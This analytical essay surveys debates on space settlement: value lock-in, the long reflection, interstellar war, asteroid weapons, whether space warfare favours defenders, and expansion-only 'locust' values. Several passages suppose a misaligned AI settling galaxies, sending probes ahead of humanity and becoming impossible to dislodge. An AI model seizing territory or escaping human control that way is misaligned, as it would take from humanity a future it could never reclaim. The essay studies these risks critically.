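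Gaining safety in this way can do more harm than good. MacAskill and Assadi describe a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioweapons from 1 percent to zero but make every later future 5 percent worse. If a good future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. They suggest putting expiry clauses in major treaties and delaying the division of space resources. Hanson goes further and thinks that any central power strong enough to regulate competition between values is the most likely way for them to become fixed.

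### The long reflection

Some philosophers would postpone permanent choices until people know more about what is good. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, defines this "long reflection" as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value, possibly before deciding whether to spread to the stars (quoted in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*). Ord has suggested centuries or more, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years. Both would first reduce existential risk to a very low level. By Ord's measure, waiting even a million years would mean losing only about 0.015 percent of the galaxies still within reach.

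Hanson's objections are political. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), he argues that irreversible change is ordinary, because many small choices add up within decades to something nobody could practically reverse. Preventing it for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. People would get used to a static society and come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever, and the long reflection would become the lock-in it was meant to prevent. Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, similarly expects it to need authoritarian institutions, and asks why people who had managed 10,000 years of collective philosophy would ever want to stop.

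*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises a different worry, that people who stopped growing and settling new places would become worse at thinking. In war and commerce, people suffer for misunderstanding the world, and without such pressure ideas might spread because they were flattering or fashionable. Japan shut itself off for two centuries without making any great advance. In a society without growth, one person's gain is another's loss, so moral argument could become a way to demand a larger share. The essay recommends reflecting while humanity expands.

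A long reflection would be difficult across interstellar distances, because settlers who had already left would learn its conclusions years or millennia late and might not accept them. Ord wants only the bare minimum of binding international rules, which answers part of Hanson's objection if the rules forbid a few specific acts and leave ordinary change alone. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill has since treated the long reflection as just one form of a wider idea, a society that does not know its destination but is well placed to find a good one.

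A ban on only interstellar missions would leave the solar system open for growth. If energy use grew by 2 percent a year, it would take about 1,500 years to reach the Sun's entire output. A period of reflection lasting a few centuries could therefore coexist with ordinary economic growth, though one lasting 10,000 years could not unless growth slowed almost to nothing. Even the shorter period would need rules about who may collect the Sun's energy in the meantime, since a group that held most of it could decide for everyone else once the reflection ended.

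## What political theory and history suggest about a divided space civilisation

If nobody locks in humanity's values before people leave Earth, settlements will develop their own and have to coexist without a common government. Scholars of international relations have long studied the same problem among states. Torres and the political scientist Deudney have applied that work to space, and both concluded that expansion could make people less safe.

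### Torres's path from settlement to war

Torres made the argument in 2018, in a paper for the journal *Futures* and in the Nautilus essay. It starts from the claim that settlers on different planets would evolve differently, as animals do on separate islands. People who used technology to redesign their bodies and brains would change much faster. Each population would also develop its own language, religion and politics. Eventually some might doubt that the others were conscious and feel no duty towards them.

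A population that does not know what its neighbours intend has reason to arm itself. The neighbours cannot tell whether the weapons are for defence, so they arm too, and both sides move closer to a war that neither wants. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma.

On Earth, people escape the dilemma by accepting a common authority. Torres doubts that one could work across space, and compares such an authority to a police force that arrives three weeks after a robbery. The planet Gliese 581 d, for example, is 20.4 light-years away. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would need about 80 years to get there, and news of its arrival would take another 20 to reach Earth.

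Deterrence might keep the peace instead, as it did between the United States and the Soviet Union. Torres expects it to fail in space, because a victim with a huge number of neighbours might never learn who had attacked it, and advanced weapons might leave it unable to strike back. A civilisation could then decide that attacking first was safer than waiting, even if it wished nobody harm. The *Futures* paper concludes that every second of delay in colonising space is "immensely desirable" (quoted in *Thomas Hobbes in Space*, Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018).

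Much of Torres's argument comes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. He thought that people without a ruler fight over scarce goods, out of fear for their safety, and to gain a reputation that will deter others. Torres takes from him the claims that peace needs a common authority and that fear alone can justify a first strike. The steps about divergence, distance and deterrence come from biology, physics and Cold War strategy. If Hobbes was wrong about life without a ruler, settlers could diverge, escape all government and still live in peace.

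Hobbes himself gave a reason for doubt when he observed in *Leviathan* that kings have no ruler above them and are always ready to fight one another, yet their subjects escape the misery of people with no government. Torres considers modern versions of this point, such as the theories that democracies, or countries that trade with each other, tend not to go to war. Torres replies that nothing guarantees that settlements will be democratic or will trade. That is true, but it shows only that war is possible, and a case for indefinite delay needs some estimate of how likely war is.

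Philosophical Disquisitions argues that isolation would make war less likely. Settlements that share no resources and seldom communicate have far less to fight about than people on a crowded Earth. Torres's argument requires distances that are too great for a government to rule across but short enough for neighbours to threaten one another. A first strike also becomes harder to justify as distance grows. Attackers who set out for Gliese 581 d at a quarter of the speed of light would be acting on news that was 20 years old when they left and about 100 years old when they arrived. A nervous government might still attack because waiting for clear evidence seemed too dangerous, but it would have to guess what its neighbours would be like a century later.

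### Ćirković's reply

The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019). He considers the *Futures* paper the best argument against settlement, but he rejects most of its premises.

He doubts that minds running on computers would keep human motives for war. Aggression and attachment to territory evolved through natural selection, whereas these minds could copy themselves easily without competing for food, mates or land. Ideologies might still clash, but he thinks anyone who expects such minds to fight over them has to show why.

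Ćirković also objects that Torres treats every kind of settlement alike. He considers signal delays within the solar system trivial and compares delays of years or decades to those of ancient empires. In his view, only delays of thousands of years or more would have some of the effects Torres describes. He calls it naive to suggest that a colony on Mars would lead to new species and deadly conflict.

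Ćirković thinks Torres exaggerates the weapons too. Pulling apart the stars of the Milky Way would require converting the mass of more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy, and would take at least tens of millions of years. This rules out one kind of galaxy-destroying weapon, but an attacker who only wanted to kill the inhabitants would need far less energy. Ćirković is more convincing when he argues that raiders would have no reason to attack a defended star system while billions of undefended stars were available, and that people who wanted to spread a creed could broadcast it.

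Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an AI of any intelligence could have almost any goal. In one of his replies, Ćirković denies that a settled universe would therefore contain every kind of mind in equal measure. He argues that an AI that wanted to build as many spaceships as possible would easily defeat one that wanted to make paperclips, so the first AI's values would spread and the second's would die out. But this is hard to reconcile with his claim that future minds will leave natural selection behind. If expansionist goals drive out the rest, selection is still operating, and it may favour minds that compete.

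Ćirković's moral objection is that Torres's argument would also condemn diversity on Earth. New technology could produce strange minds here even if nobody left, and they would be within easy reach of one another. Anyone who thinks diversity leads to war would therefore have to suppress it on Earth. Ćirković blames history's worst atrocities on attempts to impose uniformity.

Ćirković also thinks delaying colonisation would be harmful, because it would leave humanity exposed to natural disasters and leave the galaxy to any aliens who wanted it. Torres assumes there are no aliens. If there are, and Torres is right about war, they could easily destroy people who had stayed on one planet. Ćirković estimates that around 10⁴⁶ lives are at stake, compared with Bostrom's 10³⁸.

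These are mainly risks of never leaving. Ćirković cites a chance of about one in 100 million per year that an asteroid impact causes extinction, so waiting a thousand years would add a risk of only about one in 100,000. The danger from aliens is harder to estimate, but a thousand years is short compared with the time they would need to cross the galaxy.

### Deudney's case against settlement

Deudney's book *Dark Skies* (2020), which inspired Torres's paper, is mostly about the solar system. Crawford (2022) explains in *Brightening the Skies* that Deudney supports scientific missions, asteroid defence and satellites that monitor treaties, but opposes colonies, asteroid mining and large structures in space.

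Deudney regards space technology as military technology. According to Boston Review, he calls the intercontinental ballistic missile "the quintessential space weapon" because it travels through space to reach its target in under half an hour. Earth would also be at a disadvantage in a war with a colony. A rocket leaving Earth burns almost all its fuel escaping the planet's gravity, whereas an attacker on the Moon or an asteroid could send weapons down to Earth using much less energy.

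Kenneth Roy, a retired engineer who reviewed Deudney's book for the website Centauri Dreams, replies that aircraft delivered the first nuclear weapons and that modern cruise missiles can carry warheads without entering space. Giving up space settlement would not remove either means of delivery. Deudney's history shows why governments paid for rockets, but it is weak evidence about what colonists would do with them.

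The book lists six dangers from settlement, and The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* gives Deudney's rating of each.

| Danger | What Deudney expects | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| War | Rival worlds, and later rival species, fight one another | Catastrophic |
| Asteroid attack | Somebody turns a natural danger into a weapon | Catastrophic |
| Weaker restraints | States abandon limits on nuclear arms, AI and other technologies | Serious |
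| Tyranny | Threats from space push Earth's government towards total control | Serious |
| New species | Settlers evolve, or redesign themselves, into rivals of humanity | Existential |
| Unknown dangers | More groups build more untested technology | Existential |

The Space Review criticises Deudney for not quantifying these dangers or comparing them with the dangers of staying on Earth. Bayesian Investor's *Dark Skies* (2023) finds little support for the prediction that Deudney's policies would turn out better than those he attacks. The missing comparison is a serious gap because several of the dangers, including AI, could arise without any space settlement.

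### Asteroids as weapons

In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft struck an asteroid 160 metres wide at 22,000 kilometres an hour to change its course. Deudney (2023), in *The Dawn of the Age of DART*, points out that people could use the same technique to protect Earth, to bring asteroids to miners or to bombard an enemy. Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox had already proposed "planetoid bombs" as the ultimate deterrent in the early 1960s. Open Forum's *Planet wars* quotes their suggestion that an attacker might escape retaliation because the victim could mistake the impact for a natural disaster. The astronomer Carl Sagan and his student Steven Ostro later urged delaying tests of the technique because they thought people were more likely to misuse it than to need it.

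Deudney estimates that the asteroids near Earth's orbit could release at least ten million times as much energy as all nuclear weapons, but he doubts that one country on Earth would use them against another, since the damage to the climate would ruin the attacker as well. That restraint would disappear if the attackers lived on Mars. People could learn to steer asteroids without settling space, but settlement would let an attacker destroy human life on Earth and survive. This is Deudney's best evidence that expansion would change the nature of the risk and not only its scale.

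An article in The Space Review argues that asteroids make poor weapons. Nuclear warheads are easier to hide and aim, and astronomers would probably notice a change in an asteroid's orbit years before it arrived. Earth moves its own width along its orbit in about seven minutes, so an attacker has to time the asteroid's arrival to within minutes after years of flight, and a defender can make it miss by delaying it a few minutes.

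The review concedes that a mining industry that routinely moved asteroids would eventually be able to aim them. But *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* notes that settlement could also help defenders, because bases throughout the solar system could reach more of the threatening asteroids, and reach them sooner. An attack would be easiest if the people who moved asteroids also kept the only records of their positions, so Earth would need several independent tracking systems.

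### Whether settlement would bring tyranny

Deudney has argued elsewhere that nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics almost certainly require some form of world government. He thinks such a government could stay free as long as it had no outside enemies, but that space settlements would give it enemies, and fear of attack would push it to concentrate power. He expects the settlements to be no freer, and predicts "the perfection of despotism" there.

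An article in The Space Review questions whether outside threats explain tyranny. Britain and France faced about as much danger as the European countries that became totalitarian, and North and South Korea developed very differently in similar circumstances. Roy suggests that colonies might protect freedom, because a tyrannical world government would otherwise face no outside pressure. This protection would matter more if AI can keep a regime in power indefinitely, as Finnveden and colleagues argue, but the colonies would have to become independent before the regime could stop them.

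Crawford's solution is a federation, modelled on the United States, that would guarantee rights in every settlement from the time it is founded. Alexander Hamilton, one of the founders of the United States, feared that the original states would go to war over the land to the west. Instead the federation admitted 37 more states, and its members fought one another in only one major war. Crawford adds that none of the states became totalitarian. But under this federation many states enslaved people, and settlers drove Native Americans from their land. A federation can restrain its members without protecting everyone under their power, and it might likewise fail to protect minds whose consciousness is in doubt.

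### How well the historical cases fit

Crawford argues that, for the purposes of government, the solar system is smaller than the United States was in 1787, when a message from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks. This comparison leaves out travel time. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* cites Kevin Kohler's study of the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, which suggests limits for both message and travel times.

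| Case | One-way message | Time to send a force |
|---|---|---|
| American states in 1787 | Weeks | Weeks or months |
| Kohler's limit for a government | 3 months | 6 months |
| Earth to Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 9 months, after a wait for launch |
| Earth to Pluto | About 5 hours | About 10 years |
| Earth to Proxima Centauri | 4.2 years | 42 years at a tenth of the speed of light |

In 1787 orders and soldiers travelled at roughly the same speed. A federation that included Mars could make decisions within the hour but might need years to send anyone to enforce them, so it would depend on local police and courts to obey it. Faster ships would help within the solar system, but Proxima Centauri would still be outside Kohler's limits because even a message would take about 17 times too long. Ćirković's comparison with ancient empires is therefore too generous. Longer lives might make settlers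 more patient, but help would still arrive years after a crisis.

The history of colonies suggests that distant settlements will break away. Deudney also points to the failure of plans to federate the British Empire, though Crawford finds that analogy forced. It is much less clear that independent settlements would fight one another. European empires fought over trade routes and land that other people occupied. The rest of the solar system has no known inhabitants to conquer, and few goods would be worth sending between star systems.

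The Cold War is a poor guide to deterrence between space settlements, which could be harder in some ways and easier in others. Torres is right that deterrence becomes harder with more actors, since two rivals form one pair and a hundred settlements form 4,950. But Cold War leaders might have had only minutes to decide whether an alarm was real. Governments whose enemies were years away would have longer to check, unless the weapons travelled at nearly the speed of light and so arrived soon after they could be detected.

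Hobbes's problem, the lack of a common power to keep the peace, may be most serious in the outer solar system. A settlement near Pluto could quarrel with Earth by radio within a day and, with better rockets, attack it within a few years, but Earth's police could not get there in time to prevent either. Theories that assume fixed borders would still need revision. The Space Review notes that France and Germany are always neighbours, while the distance between Earth and Mars keeps changing.

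### Minds designed to differ or to agree

Divergence through natural selection would take many thousands of years, but people who could design minds might produce it within a generation. Deudney expects AI systems to be among the intelligent species that spread through space. AI could therefore cause the danger Torres describes to arise as early as the first settlements in the solar system, rather than in the distant future.

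Roy replies that AI will arrive whether or not anybody settles space, and that only a totalitarian world government could prevent it. He would rather move dangerous research to isolated stations that people could destroy if something went wrong. Isolation might contain an engineered organism, but an AI could transmit itself out by radio. He is right that settlement would not create the technology, but it would let each group keep its own AI design where no neighbour could object to it or inspect it.

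Variety might also make peace more likely. Commenting on Torres's post *Could the Maxipok rule have catastrophic consequences?* (philosophytorres, 2017), a reader called Yosarian2 argued that a civilisation in which people, AI systems and other minds shared ideas would know more than a uniform one, be hard to defeat, and have little reason to attack others for being strange. This seems plausible for minds that stay in contact, but Torres worries about those that lose it.

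In the same post, Torres linked to another paper, which argued that only a "singleton", a single superintelligent AI with power over everyone, could prevent a constant state of war on Earth. If copies of that AI travelled with the settlers, like Forethought's nightwatchmen, they would not have to wait for orders or help from Earth, whereas Torres's objection to a government in space assumes that the police have to come from somewhere else.

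A commenter called turchin warned that a singleton would replace known risks with unknown ones. It might be misaligned or have to fight a war to gain control, and nothing could replace it if it stopped working. Torres called these good points and concluded that they made learning to control such an AI even more important. Ćirković thinks every realistic singleton might be morally repugnant.

Overseers who arrived after the settlers might meet the resistance that Stone expects. If a colony armed itself against them, its neighbours would have to guess what the weapons were for.

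## Whether distant civilisations could conquer one another

The danger from a neighbour's weapons depends on how hard they are to stop. Space would be defence-dominant if territory or resources there were much easier to hold than to seize. A misaligned AI that had settled a defence-dominant galaxy would be almost impossible to remove, but it would also struggle to take galaxies that others had settled first. If attack were easier, people might one day drive the AI out of its galaxy, but it might also drive them out of theirs.

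In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge used physics to analyse an imagined war between the Milky Way and Andromeda. Each galaxy belongs to a civilisation of AI systems that uses all of the galaxy's energy and has nothing useful left to invent. Millidge compared lasers, projectiles travelling close to the speed of light, and invasion fleets. He warns that he is not a physicist, but concluded that the attacker would have to use far more mass and energy than the defender. A surprise attack might cripple a careless civilisation, but it would be very unlikely to wipe out a prepared one. The podcast host Rob Wiblin presented the analysis to a wider audience in 2026.

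### Lasers

A laser gives no warning, because no signal can arrive before the beam does. Wiblin supposes that a galaxy's Dyson swarms could together aim 10³⁵ watts at one planet. That is the output of about 260 million Suns, a small part of what a large galaxy produces. Tearing Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2 × 10³² joules, which the beam would deliver in about two milliseconds. Wiblin's figure of a few microseconds is hundreds of times too short, but nobody on the planet could escape in either time.

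A more serious problem is that light spreads out as it travels. A laser makes a spot with a radius of 1.22 × λ × L/D, where λ is the wavelength, L is the distance and D is the width of the aperture, the opening the light leaves through. The table's figures are for green light with a wavelength of 500 nanometres.

| Width of the aperture | Radius of the spot in Andromeda | Radius of the spot at Proxima Centauri |
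|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 14 billion km | 24,000 km |
| 1,000 km | 14 million km | 24 km |
| 2.3 million km | 6,400 km, the radius of Earth | 11 metres |

A laser beam fired from Andromeda through a one-kilometre aperture would spread into a disc with a radius almost 100 times the Earth–Sun distance by the time it reached us. Space-Warfare-Analysis' *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned critique of Millidge, says his biggest mistake concerns this spread, but it overestimates the aperture needed, putting it at 100 to 1,000 times the Earth–Sun distance. Focusing the beam on a planet-sized spot would take an aperture 2.3 million kilometres wide, about six times the distance to the Moon. A Dyson swarm as wide as Earth's orbit would be 130 times as wide as the required aperture, but nobody knows how to keep the light waves from its lasers in step across millions of kilometres.

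The critique also objects that lasers on opposite sides of a galaxy could not coordinate during a battle, since signals between them take up to 100,000 years. This delay would prevent sudden changes of target, but each swarm could still aim its beam at the same planet on a schedule agreed long before.

Even badly focused lasers could make a planet uninhabitable. One-kilometre apertures would spread the beam over a 14-billion-kilometre disc, but if the attacker used 10³⁵ watts, Earth would still receive about 110,000 times as much power as it gets from sunlight, enough to boil the oceans within days. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) concludes that lasers are ineffective between galaxies, but it uses a spot 1,000 times wider than its own formula gives, and so underestimates the beam's intensity by a factor of a million.

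The defender's main protection is the time light takes to travel. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. If a habitat changed its speed by one kilometre a second at the start of those five million years, it would end up about 17 light-years from where the attacker expected it, ignoring gravity. A beam wide enough to cover every place the habitat might have gone would be about a thousandth as bright as sunlight on Earth.

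Millidge therefore advises defenders to leave their planets and stars. They would draw the hydrogen out of the stars and use it as fuel in billions of habitats that changed course at random. According to the critique, scattered habitats give off as much waste heat as crowded ones, so an attacker could still find them, but it would learn only where they had been millions of years earlier. Wiblin notes that mobile habitats would collect energy less efficiently than Dyson swarms, so a civilisation that chose this defence would have to give up some energy for safety.

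On balance, the limits on lasers help the defender, as the critique concludes. A defender fires at short range, where the beam hardly spreads. At one light-hour, about a billion kilometres, a one-kilometre laser makes a spot with a radius of only 660 metres. The same formula limits telescopes, so attackers would need enormous telescopes to choose their targets. But these limits would also make retaliation harder, and a civilisation that could not retaliate might be less able to deter an attack.

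### Projectiles close to the speed of light

At 90 percent of the speed of light, each kilogram of a projectile carries as much energy as 28 million tonnes of TNT. Unlike a laser beam, a projectile can carry sensors and engines, so it can look for targets as it approaches and follow a habitat that tries to dodge. But it travels more slowly than the light from its launch, so a defender who sees the launch has time to prepare.

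| Distance of the attacker | Warning at 50% of light speed | Warning at 90% | Warning at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxima Centauri | 4.2 years | 5.6 months | 15 days |
| Far side of the Milky Way | 75,000 years | 8,300 years | 760 years |
| Andromeda | 2.5 million years | 278,000 years | 25,000 years |

These figures are the defender's best case. The essay *Colder War* argues instead that a solar system would not see such an attack coming until it was too late. With present technology, that is probably right. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, estimated that a telescope like Hubble might detect a simple interstellar probe 12 to 24 hours before it hit Earth at 12 percent of the speed of light. The impact would release over 20 times as much energy as all the world's nuclear weapons. A galaxy-wide civilisation could place sensors far outside its own borders, but its enemies could also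 build colder and darker projectiles.

Once defenders have found a projectile, they only need to push it off course. The critique of Millidge considers a million-tonne projectile moving at 90 percent of the speed of light, one light-hour from a target 100 kilometres across. It estimates that the push would take about 10²⁰ joules, which it describes as far more than a nudge. But the attacker had to give the projectile over a million times as much energy.

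The critique assumes the defender has 4,000 seconds to act, the projectile's full flight time from that distance. But light from the projectile would take an hour to reach the defender, and by then the projectile would be only 400 seconds from impact. A laser fired at once would reach it with about 210 seconds left, so the push would have to be about 20 times as strong. That would still require only about 1/60,000 as much energy as the projectile carries.

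Attackers could reduce the warning by going faster, but they could then barely steer. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers a craft so fast that a year of flight lasts less than an hour on board. If it set off from a light-year away, it would arrive only 0.15 seconds after the light from its departure. Accelerating sideways at the strength of Earth's gravity, it could shift its path by less than 50,000 kilometres during that year. It could not chase a habitat that had moved, but it could hit a planet before anyone there had time to react. Defenders might stop it by spreading dust along its likely approaches, as Wiblin suggests for projectiles in general, because even a tiny grain can destroy a probe at such speeds.

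### Invasion fleets

An attacker can destroy a distant civilisation's property with lasers and projectiles, but to take it, the attacker has to send something that can stop there. In the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), Millidge argues that the need to stop is the weakness of every invasion. A ship has to carry its own fuel for braking, and while it brakes, probably for thousands of years, its exhaust points at the defenders and could reveal the attack.

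Braking a rocket would add far more than the rough doubling of the load that Wiblin describes. Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion-powered probe needed about 14 tonnes to bring 30 grams to a stop from 80 percent of the speed of light. At the same ratio, a 1,000-tonne warship would need a starting mass of more than 450 million tonnes. A magnetic sail could brake against the thin gas between galaxies without fuel, as the critique points out, but it would give off radiation that the defenders could see.

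The survivors would then face the industry of an entire galaxy, with their own supplies millions of light-years away. Ćirković argued more generally in *Against the Empire* (2008) that expansion takes vastly more resources when newcomers have to fight for sites that others already occupy.

A very small invasion might do better than a large one. If an attacker sent ten million 14-tonne probes and the defences stopped all but one in a million, ten would land. Each could copy itself and eventually build weapons inside the galaxy, where neither distance nor warning time would protect the defender. The defender would have to find and destroy every colony while it was small. That seems feasible for a civilisation watching all its territory, but much less so for one that had left most of its galaxy empty or had lost its sensors to a bombardment.

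### Unequal opponents and shorter distances

Millidge assumes two equal sides, so his conclusion does not carry over to unequal ones. The critique goes too far in calling his result circular for this reason, because attack could still take fewer resources than defence when the sides are equal. Suppose that each unit of resources used in defence is worth a thousand used in attack. A civilisation with one star would still lose to an attacker that could use the output of ten thousand stars. People confined to the solar system therefore could not rely on defence-dominance to protect them from an AI that had settled the rest of the Milky Way. Wiblin makes a similar point about aliens, and thinks humanity will be extremely vulnerable while it depends on a few planets or a Dyson swarm around the Sun.

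By the same arithmetic, an AI that held a galaxy would be hard to remove. With a thousandfold advantage in defence, it could hold out against several hundred galaxies of the same size. Its opponents would have to gather forces from hundreds of galaxies, many tens of millions of light-years away.

Distance gives much less protection within a galaxy. From Proxima Centauri, a laser less than four kilometres wide could focus on an Earth-sized spot, and its operators would be aiming with information only 4.2 years old. A moving habitat could still dodge the beam, but a planet could not. Centauri Dreams notes that gravity binds Andromeda to the Milky Way. The two galaxies may eventually merge, which would remove most of the distance that Millidge's argument depends on.

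Sandberg likewise thinks war is likely at some distances and unlikely at others. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, he says a target on Mars is hard to hit today because it has months to move away from a missile. Better engines would remove that advantage and make a whole solar system easy to reach, so he doubts that several hostile powers could share a solar system for long. He thinks distance may favour the defender again across a galaxy, and almost certainly does on the largest scales.

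In Earth orbit, opponents are extremely close to each other. A satellite in low orbit follows a predictable path, has nothing to hide behind and is within minutes of a missile on the ground. Each kilogram moving at orbital speed has about seven times the energy of a kilogram of TNT, so even debris is a weapon. Some military theorists therefore think attackers have the advantage there. Townsend (2018), in *Space*, warns that beliefs about who has the advantage can reinforce themselves, because they shape what armed forces plan for and buy. A military that expects the attacker to win, for example, will buy weapons for attacking.

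Others think the advantage in orbit is shifting to the defender. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that an enemy has to destroy a great many satellites in a network of thousands to make a difference. This is a good argument when the threat is missiles that hit one satellite at a time, but a weaker one when it is jamming, which can affect many at once. A speaker in CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* said that nearly every country with counterspace abilities has some form of electronic warfare, while fewer have more escalatory weapons.

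The contest for the solar system would therefore take place at distances where attack may be relatively easy, before the distances between galaxies could protect anyone. An AI or a government might need to win only that contest to gain territory that nobody could later take back.

### Whether to strike first

Defence-dominance removes much of the reason for war, but a frightened civilisation might still attack a neighbour before that neighbour grew strong, as Torres feared. Korhonen used the Cold War to argue that such an attack would be a mistake. In the early 1950s some American planners wanted to fight the Soviet Union before it could build a large nuclear arsenal. Deterrence worked largely because no planner could guarantee destroying every Soviet weapon, and losing even one city was unacceptable.

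An interstellar attacker would have even less certainty, since it would be acting on old information and might miss a hidden colony. The victim would have years or decades to prepare its reply, so it would not need to keep weapons on constant alert and would be less likely to launch them by accident. Korhonen applies the argument to a home world and its own colonies as well as to aliens. It should also apply to a misaligned AI that has something to lose and can calculate risks, although an AI that had hidden enough copies of its factories might accept retaliation.

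Bystanders are another reason for restraint. According to the Dark Forest argument, named after a novel by Liu Cixin, any civilisation that finds another should destroy it at once. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) shows how much this depends on nobody else being nearby. In one example, a civilisation knows that its neighbour will attack in every later period, with a 99 percent chance of destroying it each time. If the civilisation strikes first, it has a 90 percent chance of destroying the neighbour. Either way, it has a 10 percent chance of perishing from other causes in each period. Over three periods, it can expect to last 2.63 periods if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing.

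An unseen civilisation could reverse this result by punishing an attacker or by helping a victim that had held back. Dam proves that striking is sure to remain the better choice only if the chance that an unseen civilisation acts is at most 44.5 percent. Over about two hundred periods, the limit falls to 3.9 percent. Above the limit, the right choice depends on what the unseen civilisation would do, which the attacker cannot know. This undermines any claim that simple logic requires a first strike, even against a known enemy, though it doesn't prove that a first strike is always wrong.

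### Destruction without conquest

Most of these arguments are about attackers who want to gain something. Wiblin observes that even an AI that wanted only paperclips would make more of them by staying in its own galaxy than by invading another. He makes an exception for attackers who value destruction for its own sake. Sandberg gives the example of a civilisation that cares only about reducing suffering and has a neighbour whose society causes a great deal of it. Such an attacker would value destroying a galaxy as much as capturing it.

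A universe could be defence-dominant and still be dangerous. If anyone can trigger vacuum decay, no amount of armour or distance within a galaxy would stop it. A conqueror would gain nothing from it, since it would destroy the stars along with their owners, but a weak civilisation could blackmail others by threatening to destroy everything. Millidge's analysis therefore offers some reassurance about an AI that wants more territory, but almost none about one that wants other civilisations gone and does not mind dying with them.

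### Who would keep the stars

If conquest isn't worthwhile, whoever settles a place first will probably keep it. In his essay on path-dependence for Forethought, MacAskill argues that the first division of star systems could last indefinitely. On Earth, castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until someone invented a better weapon, but at technological maturity there would be nothing better left to invent. Owners might later sell or give away some of their stars, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

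The method of dividing them would therefore matter a lot. Under a finders-keepers rule, the groups with the most power when settlement began would take almost everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. A more principled method could avoid both problems, but a mistake in its design might also be permanent.

The physics supports MacAskill's conclusion better for galaxies than for the star systems he discusses. A power with ten thousand stars might well overwhelm a neighbour with one, so the initial division of the Milky Way might last only until one owner or alliance became strong enough to take the rest. The first owner of a galaxy looks much more secure against rivals in other galaxies. Wiblin expects the settlement that decides ownership to take a few million years, after which little would change hands.

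Permanent ownership could also protect people. If an AI had taken over most of the galaxies within reach, human descendants who already held one might be able to keep it. If attackers had the advantage, they would survive only as long as the AI had no reason to remove them.

Defence-dominance also makes waiting riskier. Ord's estimate that humanity would lose very few galaxies by delaying assumes that nobody else takes them in the meantime. If a misaligned AI had already sent out probes, humanity could lose nearly everything within their reach by waiting a million years, because latecomers could not dislodge the probes.

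### Values that only spread

Settlers who care only about expansion might win most of this race. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) calls such values "locust-like", because their holders want only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. He contrasts them with an AI that wants paperclips. That AI and a civilisation with good values could gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they used them afterwards. If racing wasted resources, both would gain from an agreement to slow down. Settlers with locust-like values would refuse, because they want to use up resources.

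In Carlsmith's example, locusts burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. A civilisation that wanted to live in the galaxy would find this absurd. But if both set out from the same place, the civilisation at 80 percent of the speed of light and the locusts at 80.8 percent, the locusts would reach a galaxy 100 million light-years away 1.2 million years earlier, giving them ample time to fortify it. If they started from different galaxies, the same difference in speed would move the border between them by only about a quarter of one percent of the distance between those galaxies. Locusts from elsewhere would therefore be a much smaller problem than locusts that people had created.

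Those with good values might have other disadvantages, such as refusing to lie or to use suffering as a tool, stopping to think before expanding, or having fragile biological humans to protect. Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people tell him that space warfare favours the defender. A commenter on the talk gave about an 80 percent probability that it does, and estimated that ignoring locusts would lose about 20 percent of the future's value. The 20 percent estimate seems too low if locusts can also win the race to unclaimed galaxies, because they would then have the defender's advantage.

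Competition might not destroy everything worthwhile. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge argues that human values evolved through competition for scarce resources. Carlsmith accepts that successful locusts would have to be highly intelligent, and that consciousness may come with intelligence. But he thinks a world of unlimited competition could plausibly be very bad, and that this is reason enough not to simply allow it. Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* raises the related possibility that rapid settlement could produce a future that almost nobody would have chosen.

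Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require some limits on competition, such as a ban on creating minds with locust-like values. Like Hanson, he is frightened by the central control this would need. Any ban would also have to take effect before the first probes left, because defence-dominance would protect a galaxy full of such minds as well as any other.
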